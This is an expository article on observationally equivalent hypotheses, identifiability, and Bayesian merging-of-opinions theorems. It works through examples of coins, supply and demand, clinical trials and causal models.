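# Observational equivalence and hypotheses that near-term evidence cannot distinguish

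## What does it mean for two hypotheses to be observationally equivalent?

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they assign the same probability to every set of observations of a stated kind. No number of observations of that kind can favour one hypothesis over the other. Economists meet this problem when they try to separate supply from demand, medical researchers when they ask whether a drug helped a particular patient, and philosophers of science when two theories share all their testable predictions. The problem matters in practice because hypotheses that predict the same observations can imply different causes and different results if someone acts.

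Suppose a reporter tosses a coin behind a screen and calls out results. Two listeners, Ruth and Karl, hear "heads" twice and nothing else, and they don't know how many times the coin was tossed. Each takes three explanations seriously: the coin is fair and the reporter calls out every toss; the coin has two heads; or the coin is fair and the reporter keeps quiet about tails. Ruth gives these probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Karl, who is more suspicious of the reporter, gives them 40%, 20% and 40%.

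| "Heads" reports so far | Ruth: fair / two-headed / selective reporter | Karl: fair / two-headed / selective reporter | Both: chance that the next report is "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 / 40 / 20 | 40 / 20 / 40 | 80% |
| 1 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 25 / 50 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 2.0 / 65.3 / 32.7 | 2.0 / 32.7 / 65.3 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 0.1 / 66.6 / 33.3 | 0.1 / 33.3 / 66.6 | 99.97% |
| no limit | 0 / 66.7 / 33.3 | 0 / 33.3 / 66.7 | 100% |

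Ruth and Karl make the same forecast of the next report at every step, and both soon discard the honest reporter with the fair coin. Theorems on the merging of opinions establish this kind of agreement, which is about future observations. But Ruth's probabilities for the two remaining causes settle at 67% and 33%, and Karl's at 33% and 67%. Another million reports would not change these probabilities, but they lead to different predictions about the coin itself. If Ruth and Karl could look behind the screen at the next toss, Ruth would expect heads with probability 83% and Karl with probability 67%.

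### Bayes' rule in odds form

We can treat each hypothesis as a probability distribution over observations, which assigns a probability to every sequence of reports the listeners might hear. If the reporter is honest and the coin is fair, a run of n "heads" has probability 1/2ⁿ. The run has probability 1 if the coin is two-headed, and also if the reporter is selective and only ever calls heads. These last two hypotheses assign the same probability to every sequence of reports, so the reports can't change their odds relative to each other.

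Bayes' rule tells a person how to get from a prior (the probabilities held before seeing some evidence E) to a posterior (the probabilities held afterwards). For two hypotheses it takes this form:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = (P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)) × (P(H₁) / P(H₂))

The left side is the posterior odds, and the right side is the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Ruth begins with even odds between the two-headed coin and the honest fair one. Each report of "heads" has a likelihood ratio of 2, so after ten reports her odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the two-headed coin. Between the two-headed coin and the selective reporter, she begins at 2 to 1 and stays there, because each report has a likelihood ratio of 1. Her probability for the selective reporter still rises from 20% to 33%, because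 the honest fair coin is nearly ruled out and its 40% goes to the other two hypotheses in proportion to their prior probabilities.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1 can accumulate until it separates two hypotheses, but evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 cannot. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 50.1% of the time. A single toss gives almost no evidence about which is true, but about 1.5 million tosses would typically produce odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct hypothesis. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, the economist Koopmans (1949) insisted on separating the problems caused by a finite sample from those that would remain with an infinite one. To isolate the second kind, he assumed that the investigator knows the whole probability distribution of the observations.

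Likelihood ratios also depend on what a person thinks of the source. In an example from the online essay *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, a Mr N declares a drug unsafe. A listener who is sure that Mr N would say so whatever the facts updates their odds by 0.005 decibels on a logarithmic scale, a likelihood ratio of about 1.001. A listener who half trusts him updates much more, so the two end up further apart than they began after hearing the same words.

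### Identifiability and the identified set

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) gave a formal definition in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. They distinguished the structure assumed to underlie the data from the distribution of observed variables that the structure generates. Two structures are equivalent if they generate the same distribution. More data can only bring an investigator closer to knowing that distribution: "Anything not implied in this distribution is not a possible object of statistical inference."

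A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the stated kind would determine its value. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) uses θ₁ ~ θ₂ to mean that two settings of a model's unknowns yield the same distribution of data. A quantity a(θ) is then identified if θ₁ ~ θ₂ always implies a(θ₁) = a(θ₂). So a quantity can be identifiable while the hypothesis as a whole is not. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, give a simple example in which a variable's average is the difference μ₁ − μ₂ of two unknown numbers. Enough data will determine the difference, say 4, but the pair could still be 5 and 1, or 104 and 100.

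The identified set consists of the values that remain possible once the distribution of the data is fully known. For μ₁ and μ₂, it is an entire line of number pairs. If the investigator also assumes that μ₂ is three times μ₁, the line shrinks to the single point μ₁ = −2 and μ₂ = −6, but this precision depends on an assumption that the investigator cannot test with the data.

The coin works the same way. Let the quantity of interest be the chance that the coin lands heads, and suppose the reports run on forever without a "tails". With the three explanations that Ruth and Karl entertain, the identified set has two members, ½ and 1. If they also allow biased coins, the set includes every chance above zero, since a reporter who suppresses tails can make any such coin sound two-headed. If they trust the reporter completely, only 1 is left. The reports are the same in all three cases. This illustrates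 the rule in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) that identification is always relative to a target, the distribution of the observed data and a set of assumptions. Lewbel (2018) points out in *The Identification Zoo* that even randomized experiments need assumptions, for example that subjects do not drop out selectively and do not affect one another.

Whether two hypotheses can be distinguished sometimes depends on how the data turn out. In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) define a quantity as identifiable at a particular observation if it has the same value in every possible world that would produce that observation. Ruth and Karl have a problem because they happened not to hear "tails". A single "tails" would settle the question for them, because only the honest reporter with a fair coin can produce one.

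Gustafson writes in *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* that a conventional analysis ends with the identified set, while a Bayesian one ends with the set and a posterior distribution over it. Ruth's and Karl's posteriors cover the same two points and differ only because their priors did. Evidence cannot change the odds between hypotheses in the same equivalence class, but it can change the probabilities of individual hypotheses, as the coin tosses did with Ruth's for ½ and 1. Dufour and Hsiao's claim that a parameter must be identifiable for its posterior to differ from its prior at all is therefore a little too strong.

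Observational equivalence does not always prevent a decision. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026), a paper on judging one way of taking measurements from data collected under another, requires only that all the equivalent models give the same result for the value being estimated. The dispute between Ruth and Karl matters to someone about to buy the coin, but someone betting on the next report can ignore it.

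### Four situations that look alike

"No evidence can tell these apart" may describe any of four situations, and they have different remedies.

In the case that looks hopeless, the hypotheses agree on everything anyone could observe, at any date and by any means. Suppose the coin is melted down, the reporter dies without telling anybody, and the calls left no other trace. The coin either had two heads or did not, but only considerations other than fit to data can favour one answer, perhaps background knowledge about coins and reporters, or simplicity. Occasionally two such hypotheses turn out to be the same theory in different notations, and then there is nothing to settle. If someone finds a new kind of observation that distinguishes the hypotheses, they were never equivalent in this sense. Koopmans and Reiersol considered it a breach of scientific honesty to add an assumption just because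 it yields an answer. They wanted assumptions to rest on prior knowledge, and possibly on simplicity, whether or not the quantity of interest then became identifiable.

Other hypotheses are equivalent only up to a certain date. Suppose that from 1 January the reporter's employer requires him to report every toss, including tails. Until then, the two-headed coin and the selective reporter are equivalent. Afterwards, one "tails" refutes the two-headed coin, and each "heads" doubles the odds in its favour. Anyone who has to decide before January cannot use that evidence. Something similar happens in economics when the relations being studied change permanently, for instance after a change of policy regime. Two models can fit the old data equally well but not both fit the new data, which is why Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001), in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, considered using such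 structural breaks to discriminate between equivalent models. However, researchers usually cannot arrange a break, and a break helps only if the models make different predictions about what follows it. If someone finds evidence before the date that distinguishes the hypotheses, they were not equivalent up to that date.

In a third group of cases, the hypotheses make the same predictions about what people see when they only watch, but different predictions about an experiment nobody has run. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) calls such models observationally but not interventionally equivalent. Koopmans gave an example in 1949. Suppose that at price p, buyers demand the quantity 10 − p and sellers supply 2 + p, with random shifts in both from one period to the next. A prankster who knows these equations adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and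 calls the result "demand". He then adds two fifths of the demand equation to three fifths of the supply equation and calls that "supply". His demand curve still slopes down and his supply curve still slopes up. Every observed price and quantity satisfies the true equations and therefore satisfies his too, so, as Koopmans notes, no number of observations will expose him.

The two versions predict different effects of policy. With the numbers above, a tax of 1 per unit cuts the average quantity sold by 0.5 according to the true equations and by 0.125 according to the prankster's, so imposing the tax would show which version is true. If the good is a crop, rainfall data might also distinguish them. Suppose that rainfall shifts supply and has no direct effect on demand. The prankster's false demand equation would then include rainfall, which the assumption rules out, and the true demand curve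 becomes identifiable. This method fails if rainfall does not in fact affect supply, and even when it works, the supply curve remains unidentifiable.

The same thing happens in machine learning. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures, each showing three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When they edited single digits so that shape and colour could indicate different labels, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels in 26% of cases, exactly as often as colour-based labels did. More pictures from the original source would not have revealed this disagreement. They also prove that if two models fit all the observations but give different answers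 under some admissible intervention, no method that learns from observation alone can guarantee zero error under intervention, at any sample size. In the worst case, such a method's expected error rate is at least half the share of admissible interventions on which the two models disagree.

One remedy is to list every candidate model that fits, then make an edit on which some of them disagree and remove those that predicted its result incorrectly. This repeats until no permitted edit can distinguish the remaining models, which took 13.6 edits per image on average. The remaining models may still differ in their inner workings, but they predict the same result for every permitted edit. The guarantee holds only if the true model was on the original list. Where a network bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, guarantees about that component could fail without warning. Twenty random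 checks refuted 69% of these guarantees.

Finally, the quantity of interest may compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and only the first can be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The effect of the new programme on that child is the difference between the test scores the child would get under each, but only one of those scores can be observed. Experiments have the same limitation, because they also put each child in only one programme.

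A well-run randomised trial identifies the average effect, since the two groups give the average score under each programme. But opposite individual effects can produce the same average. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a trial in which average health is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, with the same scatter around both. In one model, patients keep their rank when the dose changes. In another, the ranks reverse between those two doses, so whoever did best at 4 would do worst at 6. Both models predict the same results at every dose, so no such trial can distinguish them. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5; at dose 6 she would have scored 6.9 on the first model and 12.6 on the second. A patient who scored 9.5 at dose 4 would rise to 11.4 on the first model and fall to 8.1 on the second.

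Holland saw two solutions to the problem. One is to assume enough uniformity that an earlier or later trial can stand in for the missing one, as people do when they flick a light switch off and on and conclude that it controls the light. The other is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on an individual. Both rest on assumptions that are usually untestable, though those about light switches are very plausible. De Lara regards the selection of a rank-keeping or rank-reversing model as a choice that the analyst should make openly.

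The last two situations are levels of the same hierarchy. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in distinguishing seeing (passive observation), doing (intervention) and imagining (counterfactuals). They prove that data from one level almost always fail to settle questions at higher levels. But models that agree on every counterfactual also agree on every intervention, and models that agree on every intervention also agree on every passive observation, according to *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016).

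A real dispute can belong to more than one of the four categories. For example, the sign of an intervention, meaning whether it makes the outcome better or worse than it would otherwise have been, depends on a comparison with something that did not happen. If the action is a one-off and its effects are far in the future, people have to wait for the outcome, and even then they will see only the history in which they acted.

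### A toy decision

The following decision, with invented numbers, illustrates equivalence up to a date. Someone can carry out an intervention or do nothing, which is worth 0. The intervention is worth +10 in the far future if hypothesis H-plus is true and −10 if its rival, H-minus, is true. Before deciding, they can run a near-term trial of the intervention, which succeeds with probability 0.8 under both hypotheses.

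| | If H-plus is true | If H-minus is true |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the near-term trial succeeds | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Far-future value of intervening | +10 | −10 |
| Far-future value of not intervening | 0 | 0 |

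## What do the theorems on merging opinions promise?

Suppose Ruth and Karl disagree about this intervention too. She gives H-plus a probability of 70% and he gives it 30%, so she expects the intervention to be worth +4 and he expects −4. The trial cannot bring their opinions closer, because it is equally likely to succeed under either hypothesis. Yet statisticians have proved theorems showing that different opinions merge under fairly general conditions. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarised the best-known of these: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data." The theorem is correct, but it guarantees agreement only about future observations, and only in the limit of endless data.

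### Savage's argument for agreement

Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) treated probability as a person's own degree of belief. Critics objected that science needs criteria on which all reasonable people agree. Savage replied that his axioms allow disagreement but that evidence tends to reduce it, and he proved this for a simple case.

A person has a list of rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies a probability distribution for a single observation, and given the hypothesis the observations are independent, like repeated tosses of one coin. After n observations, the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses is the product of n separate ratios, so its logarithm is a sum of n terms. If H₁ is true, the average term is

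I = Σ P(x | H₁) log [P(x | H₁) / P(x | H₂)]

where the sum runs over the possible results x of one observation. Savage calls I the information in an observation; statisticians now usually call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is positive whenever the two hypotheses give different distributions, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows roughly as n × I. With enough observations, the odds in favour of H₁ will almost certainly exceed any figure chosen beforehand. Two people who both gave H₁ some probability at the start will then both be nearly sure of it.

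Savage set aside two exceptions he called banal. If the person gives H₁ a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. And if H₁ and H₂ are observationally equivalent, I is 0 and the odds never change.

Savage concluded that, in certain contexts, a large enough body of evidence is almost sure to bring two opinions very close together if neither is extreme. But he added that for any programme of observation fixed in advance, however extensive, there are typically pairs of opinions, neither of them extreme, that the programme should not be expected to reconcile. The argument also requires people to agree on the likelihoods, meaning how probable each hypothesis makes each observation. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) list this as a separate condition in *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz have shown that disagreement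 can last when people are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result, which does not need independent observations or a list of hypotheses. Two people watch the same endless sequence of observations x₁, x₂, x₃, … Each has a probability distribution over whole sequences, P for the first person and Q for the second. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. This means the first person has not ruled out anything that the second considers possible.

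To measure how far apart the two people are, Blackwell and Dubins used the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any single event:

d(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all events A

The distance is 0 if they agree about everything and 1 if one of them is certain of something that the other rules out. Write Pₙ and Qₙ for their distributions over the whole remaining future once they have seen the first n observations. The theorem is then:

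If Q ≪ P, then d(Pₙ, Qₙ) → 0 as n → ∞, with Q-probability 1.

The last phrase means that the second person assigns probability 1 to the two opinions merging. If P ≪ Q as well, both people do. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, mention another reading, in which Q is the process that generates the data. On that reading, a person whose P satisfies the condition will eventually make accurate forecasts.

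The proof, as an online lecture, QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, presents it, follows the likelihood ratio between the two people:

Zₙ = Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ)

From the first person's point of view, Zₙ is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. For example, if P gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads and Q gives it 80%, then heads will multiply Zₙ by 1.6 and tails will multiply it by 0.4, which average to 1. A martingale that cannot go below zero settles down to some limit Z. Absolute continuity ensures that Zₙ is always the first person's expectation of Z given the data so far, and that Z is positive with Q-probability 1. A short calculation then gives

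d(Pₙ, Qₙ) = E_P[ |Z − Zₙ| given x₁, …, xₙ ] / (2Zₙ)

The numerator is how far the first person expects the ratio's final value to be from its present value. It shrinks to zero as the ratio settles, while the denominator approaches a positive number, so the distance goes to zero. Intuitively, two people who still disagreed seriously about the future would expect future observations to keep changing the ratio, so they can't still disagree that way once it has settled.

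### Two priors and one coin

QuantEcon works through an example with a coin of unknown bias. Mia expects mostly tails. Her prior, Beta(1, 8), is the one she would have if she had started with no opinion and then seen seven tails and no heads. Tom's prior is the reverse, Beta(8, 1). After k heads in n tosses, Mia's probability that the next toss lands heads is (k + 1)/(n + 9), and Tom's is (k + 8)/(n + 9). QuantEcon simulated 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time and got 386 heads. The last row of the table extends the example to 10,000 tosses with exactly 65% heads, using QuantEcon's approximation for the distance.

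| Tosses seen | Mia: next toss is heads | Tom: next toss is heads | Total variation distance over the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 88.9% | 0.99 |
| 600 | 63.5% | 64.7% | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 64.95% | 65.02% | 0.06 |

After 600 tosses, Mia and Tom differ by about one percentage point on the next toss, but by 23 points on some event in the more distant future, roughly that the long-run share of heads will exceed 64%. Mia gives this a probability of 38% and Tom 62%. Whether the coin's bias is 63% or 65% hardly affects the prediction for the next toss, but it determines whether the long-run share will exceed 64%. Tom's prior gave these 600 tosses about 59 times the probability that Mia's did. If the share of heads stays near 65%, this factor levels off at (0.65/0.35)⁷, or about 76, which is the settled ratio of the proof.

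Strictly, the theorem does not cover a coin whose bias is exactly 65%, because Mia and Tom both give probability zero to any exact value. A separate result explains why they converge here. QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins with biases drawn at random from Mia's prior, which the theorem does cover. The average distance was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Convergence was slowest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, since Tom had given such coins almost no probability.

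Shared evidence can also push people apart before it brings them together. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two polling experts and an election with four candidates, two from each party. The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning and the second gives it 7/12. They then learn who won the primaries. The first party's nominee is the candidate whom the first expert considers the weakest of the four and the second considers the strongest. Their probabilities that the first party will win move to 1/3 and 2/3, though neither expert has made a mistake. The theorem allows any number of such episodes because it restricts only what happens in the end.

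### Observations converge, causes need not

Every event in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem is a set of sequences of observations. The theorem covers a hypothesis about a hidden cause only if the observations would eventually reveal whether it is true. Ruth and Karl assigned the same probability to every sequence of coin reports from the start, so the distance between their distributions was zero at every step, even though they never agreed about whether the coin had two heads.

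Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, made this requirement explicit. They considered a formal language with arithmetic and some empirical vocabulary, and the possible worlds it can describe. A set of evidence sentences separates these worlds if, for any two worlds, at least one evidence sentence is true in one and false in the other. If a person learns, one by one, whether each sentence in such a set is true, then with probability 1 their probability for every sentence in the language, including sentences about causes, goes to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. If people agree on which sentences have probability zero, their probabilities also merge.

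This conclusion is stronger than agreement about future observations, and it depends on the separation condition. The coin reports do not meet this condition, but a look behind the screen would. In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman concluded that theorems of this kind do not apply to hypotheses that the evidence cannot separate, so they cannot answer the worry that observation leaves the choice between scientific theories open. Someone who cites them against that worry first has to show that the evidence separates the theories, which is the point in dispute.

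### No help before a deadline

Ruth and Karl's disagreement about the intervention raises a different difficulty. Suppose that H-plus and H-minus are equivalent up to a date T, when the evidence reveals which is true. Ruth and Karl both give each hypothesis nonzero probability, so absolute continuity holds in both directions and the theorem applies.

However, the odds between the hypotheses do not change until T. The total variation distance between Ruth's and Karl's forecasts of the whole future stays at 0.4, the gap between 70% and 30%, until T, when it falls to zero. They agree perfectly about everything that will happen before T, but they can't infer anything from this about what comes after. The theorem holds whether T is next week or a thousand years away, because a limit does not depend on any finite stretch at the beginning, so someone who has to decide before T can't use it.

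Exact agreement up to a date is a special case, and one might hope that slight differences between hypotheses would be enough. Savage's quantity I gives the speed of learning. Suppose that an intervention succeeds 50% of the time under one hypothesis and 51% of the time under the other, and that the first is true. The expected evidence from one observation is

½ log(0.50/0.51) + ½ log(0.50/0.49) ≈ 0.0002 nats

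A nat is the unit of evidence when logarithms are natural, so one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes log 100, or about 4.6 nats. At 0.0002 nats per observation, that requires about 23,000 observations, or 63 years at one observation a day.

| Success rates under the two hypotheses | Expected evidence per observation | Observations needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
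|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.02 nats | about 230 |
| 50% and 51% | 0.0002 nats | about 23,000 |
| 50% and 50.1% | 0.000002 nats | about 2.3 million |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Making the difference ten times smaller multiplies the required data by a hundred. These figures are only typical. In about half of all runs of 23,000 observations, the odds would fall short of 100 to 1, and in about 6% they would favour the false hypothesis.

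Meanwhile the two sides would have made almost the same forecasts. If one person gives the 51% hypothesis a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, their forecasts of the next result differ by less than one percentage point. Someone who saw only these forecasts would think their opinions had already merged.

### How strong is absolute continuity?

With a handful of possibilities, absolute continuity requires only that the first person give some probability to every possibility that the second does. The condition is much more demanding over infinite sequences. Because there are uncountably many, any distribution must give probability zero to nearly all of them individually, and two reasonable people may differ on what gets zero. The condition also doesn't depend on the size of a disagreement. As Nielsen and Stewart point out, it permits one person to give an event 99% and the other 1%,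 but it fails if the first person gives an event zero and the second gives it one in a million.

An example in QuantEcon, based on a theorem of Kakutani, shows how easily absolute continuity fails. One person expects each measurement in a series to vary around 0. Another expects the m-th measurement to vary around 2/m, with the same scatter, so they disagree less and less as the series goes on. Absolute continuity holds, and their opinions merge. If the second person instead expects the m-th measurement to vary around 2/√m, the disagreement about the next measurement still shrinks to zero, but too slowly for absolute continuity to hold, and the total variation distance over the whole future stays at 1 forever.

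Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity. A rule requiring it would need a reference distribution, and in large spaces no single distribution could serve as the standard for everyone. Earman had suggested that assigning probability zero to the same propositions might help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that defining communities this way removes the need to explain their members' agreement, but doesn't show whether real scientists meet the condition. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, cite a proof by Kalai and Lehrer that absolute continuity is necessary for merging as well as sufficient, so a cleverer proof couldn't do without it.

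What happens without it? Nielsen and Stewart keep the condition for events that a finite amount of evidence can settle, and drop it for the rest. Any P then splits into two parts,

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

where Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pˢ is certain of some event to which Q gives probability zero. They prove that the person with distribution P must give probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to polarizing, which means that the total variation distance tends to 1. The person gives no probability to any outcome in between, such as a distance that settles at 0.6. The idea of the proof is to imagine that a weighted coin decides which part of P is correct. If it is Pᵃ, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. If it is Pˢ, there is an event that one person is sure of and the other excludes, and no evidence can change a probability of 0 or 1.

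Suppose, for example, that Q treats every bias of a coin as equally likely, while P gives 90% of its weight to Q and 10% to the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair. Here δ is 0.9. If the coin is exactly fair, the person with prior P becomes convinced of it, the person with prior Q continues to give exact fairness a probability of zero, and the distance tends to 1. Yet both end up giving heads a probability close to 50% on the next toss. They have polarized over whether the long-run share of heads will be exactly one half, which no finite number of tosses can settle. The result therefore does more damage to the claim that rational people must come to agree about everything observable in principle than to the claim that they will agree about the next observation.

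The theorems also assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms do not include it. Without it, two distributions can assign the same probability to every finite run of observations but different probabilities to infinite ones. Pomatto and colleagues consider a person whose opinion is a mixture of two such distributions. Both are absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture, but the data support them equally, so the mixture never merges with either. People with compatible opinions can therefore disagree for ever in the framework that Savage used to defend personal probability.

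The second assumption is that people learn each observation with certainty. In *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, Huttegger (2015) studied cases where they do not, such as glimpsing a coin in bad light. Opinions still merge if the experience gives both people the same new probability for what they saw. They generally do not merge if the experience only shifts each person's probability by some amount from its previous value.

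The probability in the phrase "with Q-probability 1" belongs to the person whose convergence is in question. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that a related theorem, on convergence to the truth, shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will find it.

### Betting against the forecasters

*Convergence of opinions* (Vovk 2023) avoids several of these difficulties by turning the theorem into a game. At every step, two forecasters announce probabilities for the whole future. A gambler starts with one unit of money to bet against each forecaster at the odds that forecaster announces. Vovk proves that the gambler has a strategy which guarantees that either the two forecasts converge in total variation or the gambler's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, which discredits that forecaster. The theorem doesn't require the forecasters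 to agree on which infinite-horizon events have probability zero, or any assumption about the process that produces the data.

The strategy lets the gambler profit from the forecasters' disagreement. Suppose one forecaster gives heads 50% and the other gives it 80%. The gambler can arrange the bets so that heads multiplies the capital held against the first forecaster by 4/3 and the capital held against the second by 5/6. Tails multiplies them by 2/3 and 5/3, respectively. Each bet is fair according to the forecaster who accepts it, but the product of the two capitals grows by a factor of 10/9 however the coin lands. If the gambler starts with one unit against each forecaster and they disagree this way for 100 tosses, the product passes 37,000, so the gambler has at least 190 units against one of them.

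Unlike the 1962 theorem, this provides a way to tell from the data whose forecasts were at fault. In the fair-coin example, someone who bets on exact fairness will eventually ruin the person who gave it no probability. This happens slowly, since 10,000 evenly divided tosses multiply the stake by only about 80.

Vovk considers it a big disadvantage that the result, like the original, is "merely asymptotic". *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) had given versions that hold after finitely many steps, but the precise results so far cover only forecasts of the next observation. The gambler can profit only from disagreements that observations will settle. Ruth and Karl would both offer odds based on an 80% chance that the near-term trial succeeds, so no bet on the trial could discredit one of them without discrediting the other.

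## Why can people agree on every prediction and still disagree about the cause?

Ruth and Karl can agree on every forecast and still disagree about the coin because the reports depend on only part of what they are unsure about. Let φ (phi) stand for whatever fixes the probabilities of the data, and θ (theta) for whatever the decision depends on, such as the cause of the data. Two people who have learned φ agree on every prediction about further data of that kind. But each person's beliefs about θ are then the ones they held at the start, conditional on that value of φ.

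### Why learning stops at φ

Suppose the data x depend only on φ. For a given φ, then, θ makes no difference to the probability of the data:

p(x | θ, φ) = p(x | φ)

Bayes' rule for θ, with φ held fixed, gives

p(θ | φ, x) = p(x | θ, φ) p(θ | φ) / p(x | φ) = p(θ | φ)

because the two likelihood terms cancel. Nobody knows φ exactly after a finite amount of data, so a person's belief about θ is an average over the values that φ might have:

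p(θ | x) = ∫ p(θ | φ) p(φ | x) dφ

The data change only p(φ | x), the weights in this average. The other factor, p(θ | φ), comes entirely from the prior. As data accumulate, the weights concentrate on the true value φ₀, and the person's belief about θ approaches p(θ | φ₀).

For example, a clinic gives a syrup to every patient who has a certain cough and records how many recover within a week. Let φ be the long-run recovery rate and θ the reason for it. Either the syrup causes many of the recoveries (cause A), or the patients would have recovered just as often without it (cause B). Suppose φ is either 0.5 or 0.8, and Ruth and Karl consider the two values equally likely. Ruth doubts that such coughs clear up quickly by themselves. Her probability for cause A is 0.9 if the rate is 0.8, and 0.3 if it is 0.5. Karl thinks they usually do clear up quickly by themselves, and his corresponding probabilities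 are 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows what happens if exactly 80% of the patients recover.

| Patients seen | Both: rate is 0.8 | Both: next patient recovers | Ruth: cause A | Karl: cause A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65% | 60% | 15% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 76.2% | 82.4% | 18.7% |
| 20 | 97.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 19.8% |
| 50 | 99.99% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 20.0% |
| no limit | 100% | 80% | 90% | 20% |

Ruth and Karl learn something about the cause from the records, but only by learning the recovery rate. By the fiftieth patient they know the rate, and their beliefs about the cause stop changing. No set of records could have moved Ruth's probability for cause A below 30% or above 90%. In this example, the shared evidence also widens the gap between Ruth and Karl from 45 percentage points to 70.

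The more closely a person's prior ties θ to φ, the more the data can change that person's belief about θ. If Ruth had considered the cause independent of the recovery rate, the records would not have changed her belief about the cause. If she had been certain that the syrup works exactly when the rate is 0.8, the records would have made her certain of cause A. Someone with the opposite conviction would have become certain of cause B after reading the same records.

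### Doubts about what the evidence means

In the clinic, Ruth and Karl begin with very different views of what a high recovery rate would show. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) found in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that much smaller differences can keep people disagreeing if they have some doubt about how the evidence relates to the truth.

In their simplest model, two people try to learn whether the state of the world is A or B by watching the same endless series of signals, each of which is either a or b. The usual assumption is that both know how common each signal is in each state, for instance that 75% of signals are a in state A and 25% are a in state B. They can then learn the state from the long-run share of a's, so they come to agree, as in Savage's argument.

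Someone who makes this assumption and sees 600 a's in the first 1,000 signals will conclude that the state is A, because the signals favour A over B by a factor of 3²⁰⁰. Yet even in state A, the assumption implies less than one chance in a trillion trillion of so few a's. The person attributes this to bad luck and never doubts the 75%. Acemoglu and colleagues find this implausible. They point out that nuclear residue at one site in a country may be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, and that residue at three sites would probably seem conclusive. But if inspectors found residue everywhere, they would start to suspect their measurements.

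The paper therefore assumes full support, which means that each person considers every share of a's between 0 and 1 possible in either state. Let f_A(ρ) and f_B(ρ) be the probability densities that a person gives to a long-run share ρ in the two states, and let π_A and π_B be the person's prior probabilities for the states. Once the share has settled at ρ, the person's probability for A settles at

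P(A | ρ) = 1 / (1 + (π_B / π_A) × f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ))

This is again p(θ | φ), where φ is the long-run share and θ is the state. Because neither density is ever zero, even an infinite series of signals provides only limited evidence about the state.

The argument doesn't need full support. Suppose both people are 90% sure that a's make up 70% of signals in state A and 30% in state B, but allow a 10% chance in each state that the share is the other one. A series with 70% a's then favours A by 9 to 1, however long it gets. If Ruth starts with a probability of 2/3 for A and Karl with 1/3, they end at 95% and 82%. By then they make the same predictions about future signals, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees.

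### Sure of learning the truth, and sure of disagreeing

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as people's doubts about the signals shrink to nothing, each person becomes nearly certain of eventually learning the true state. Even then, people may not expect to agree with each other.

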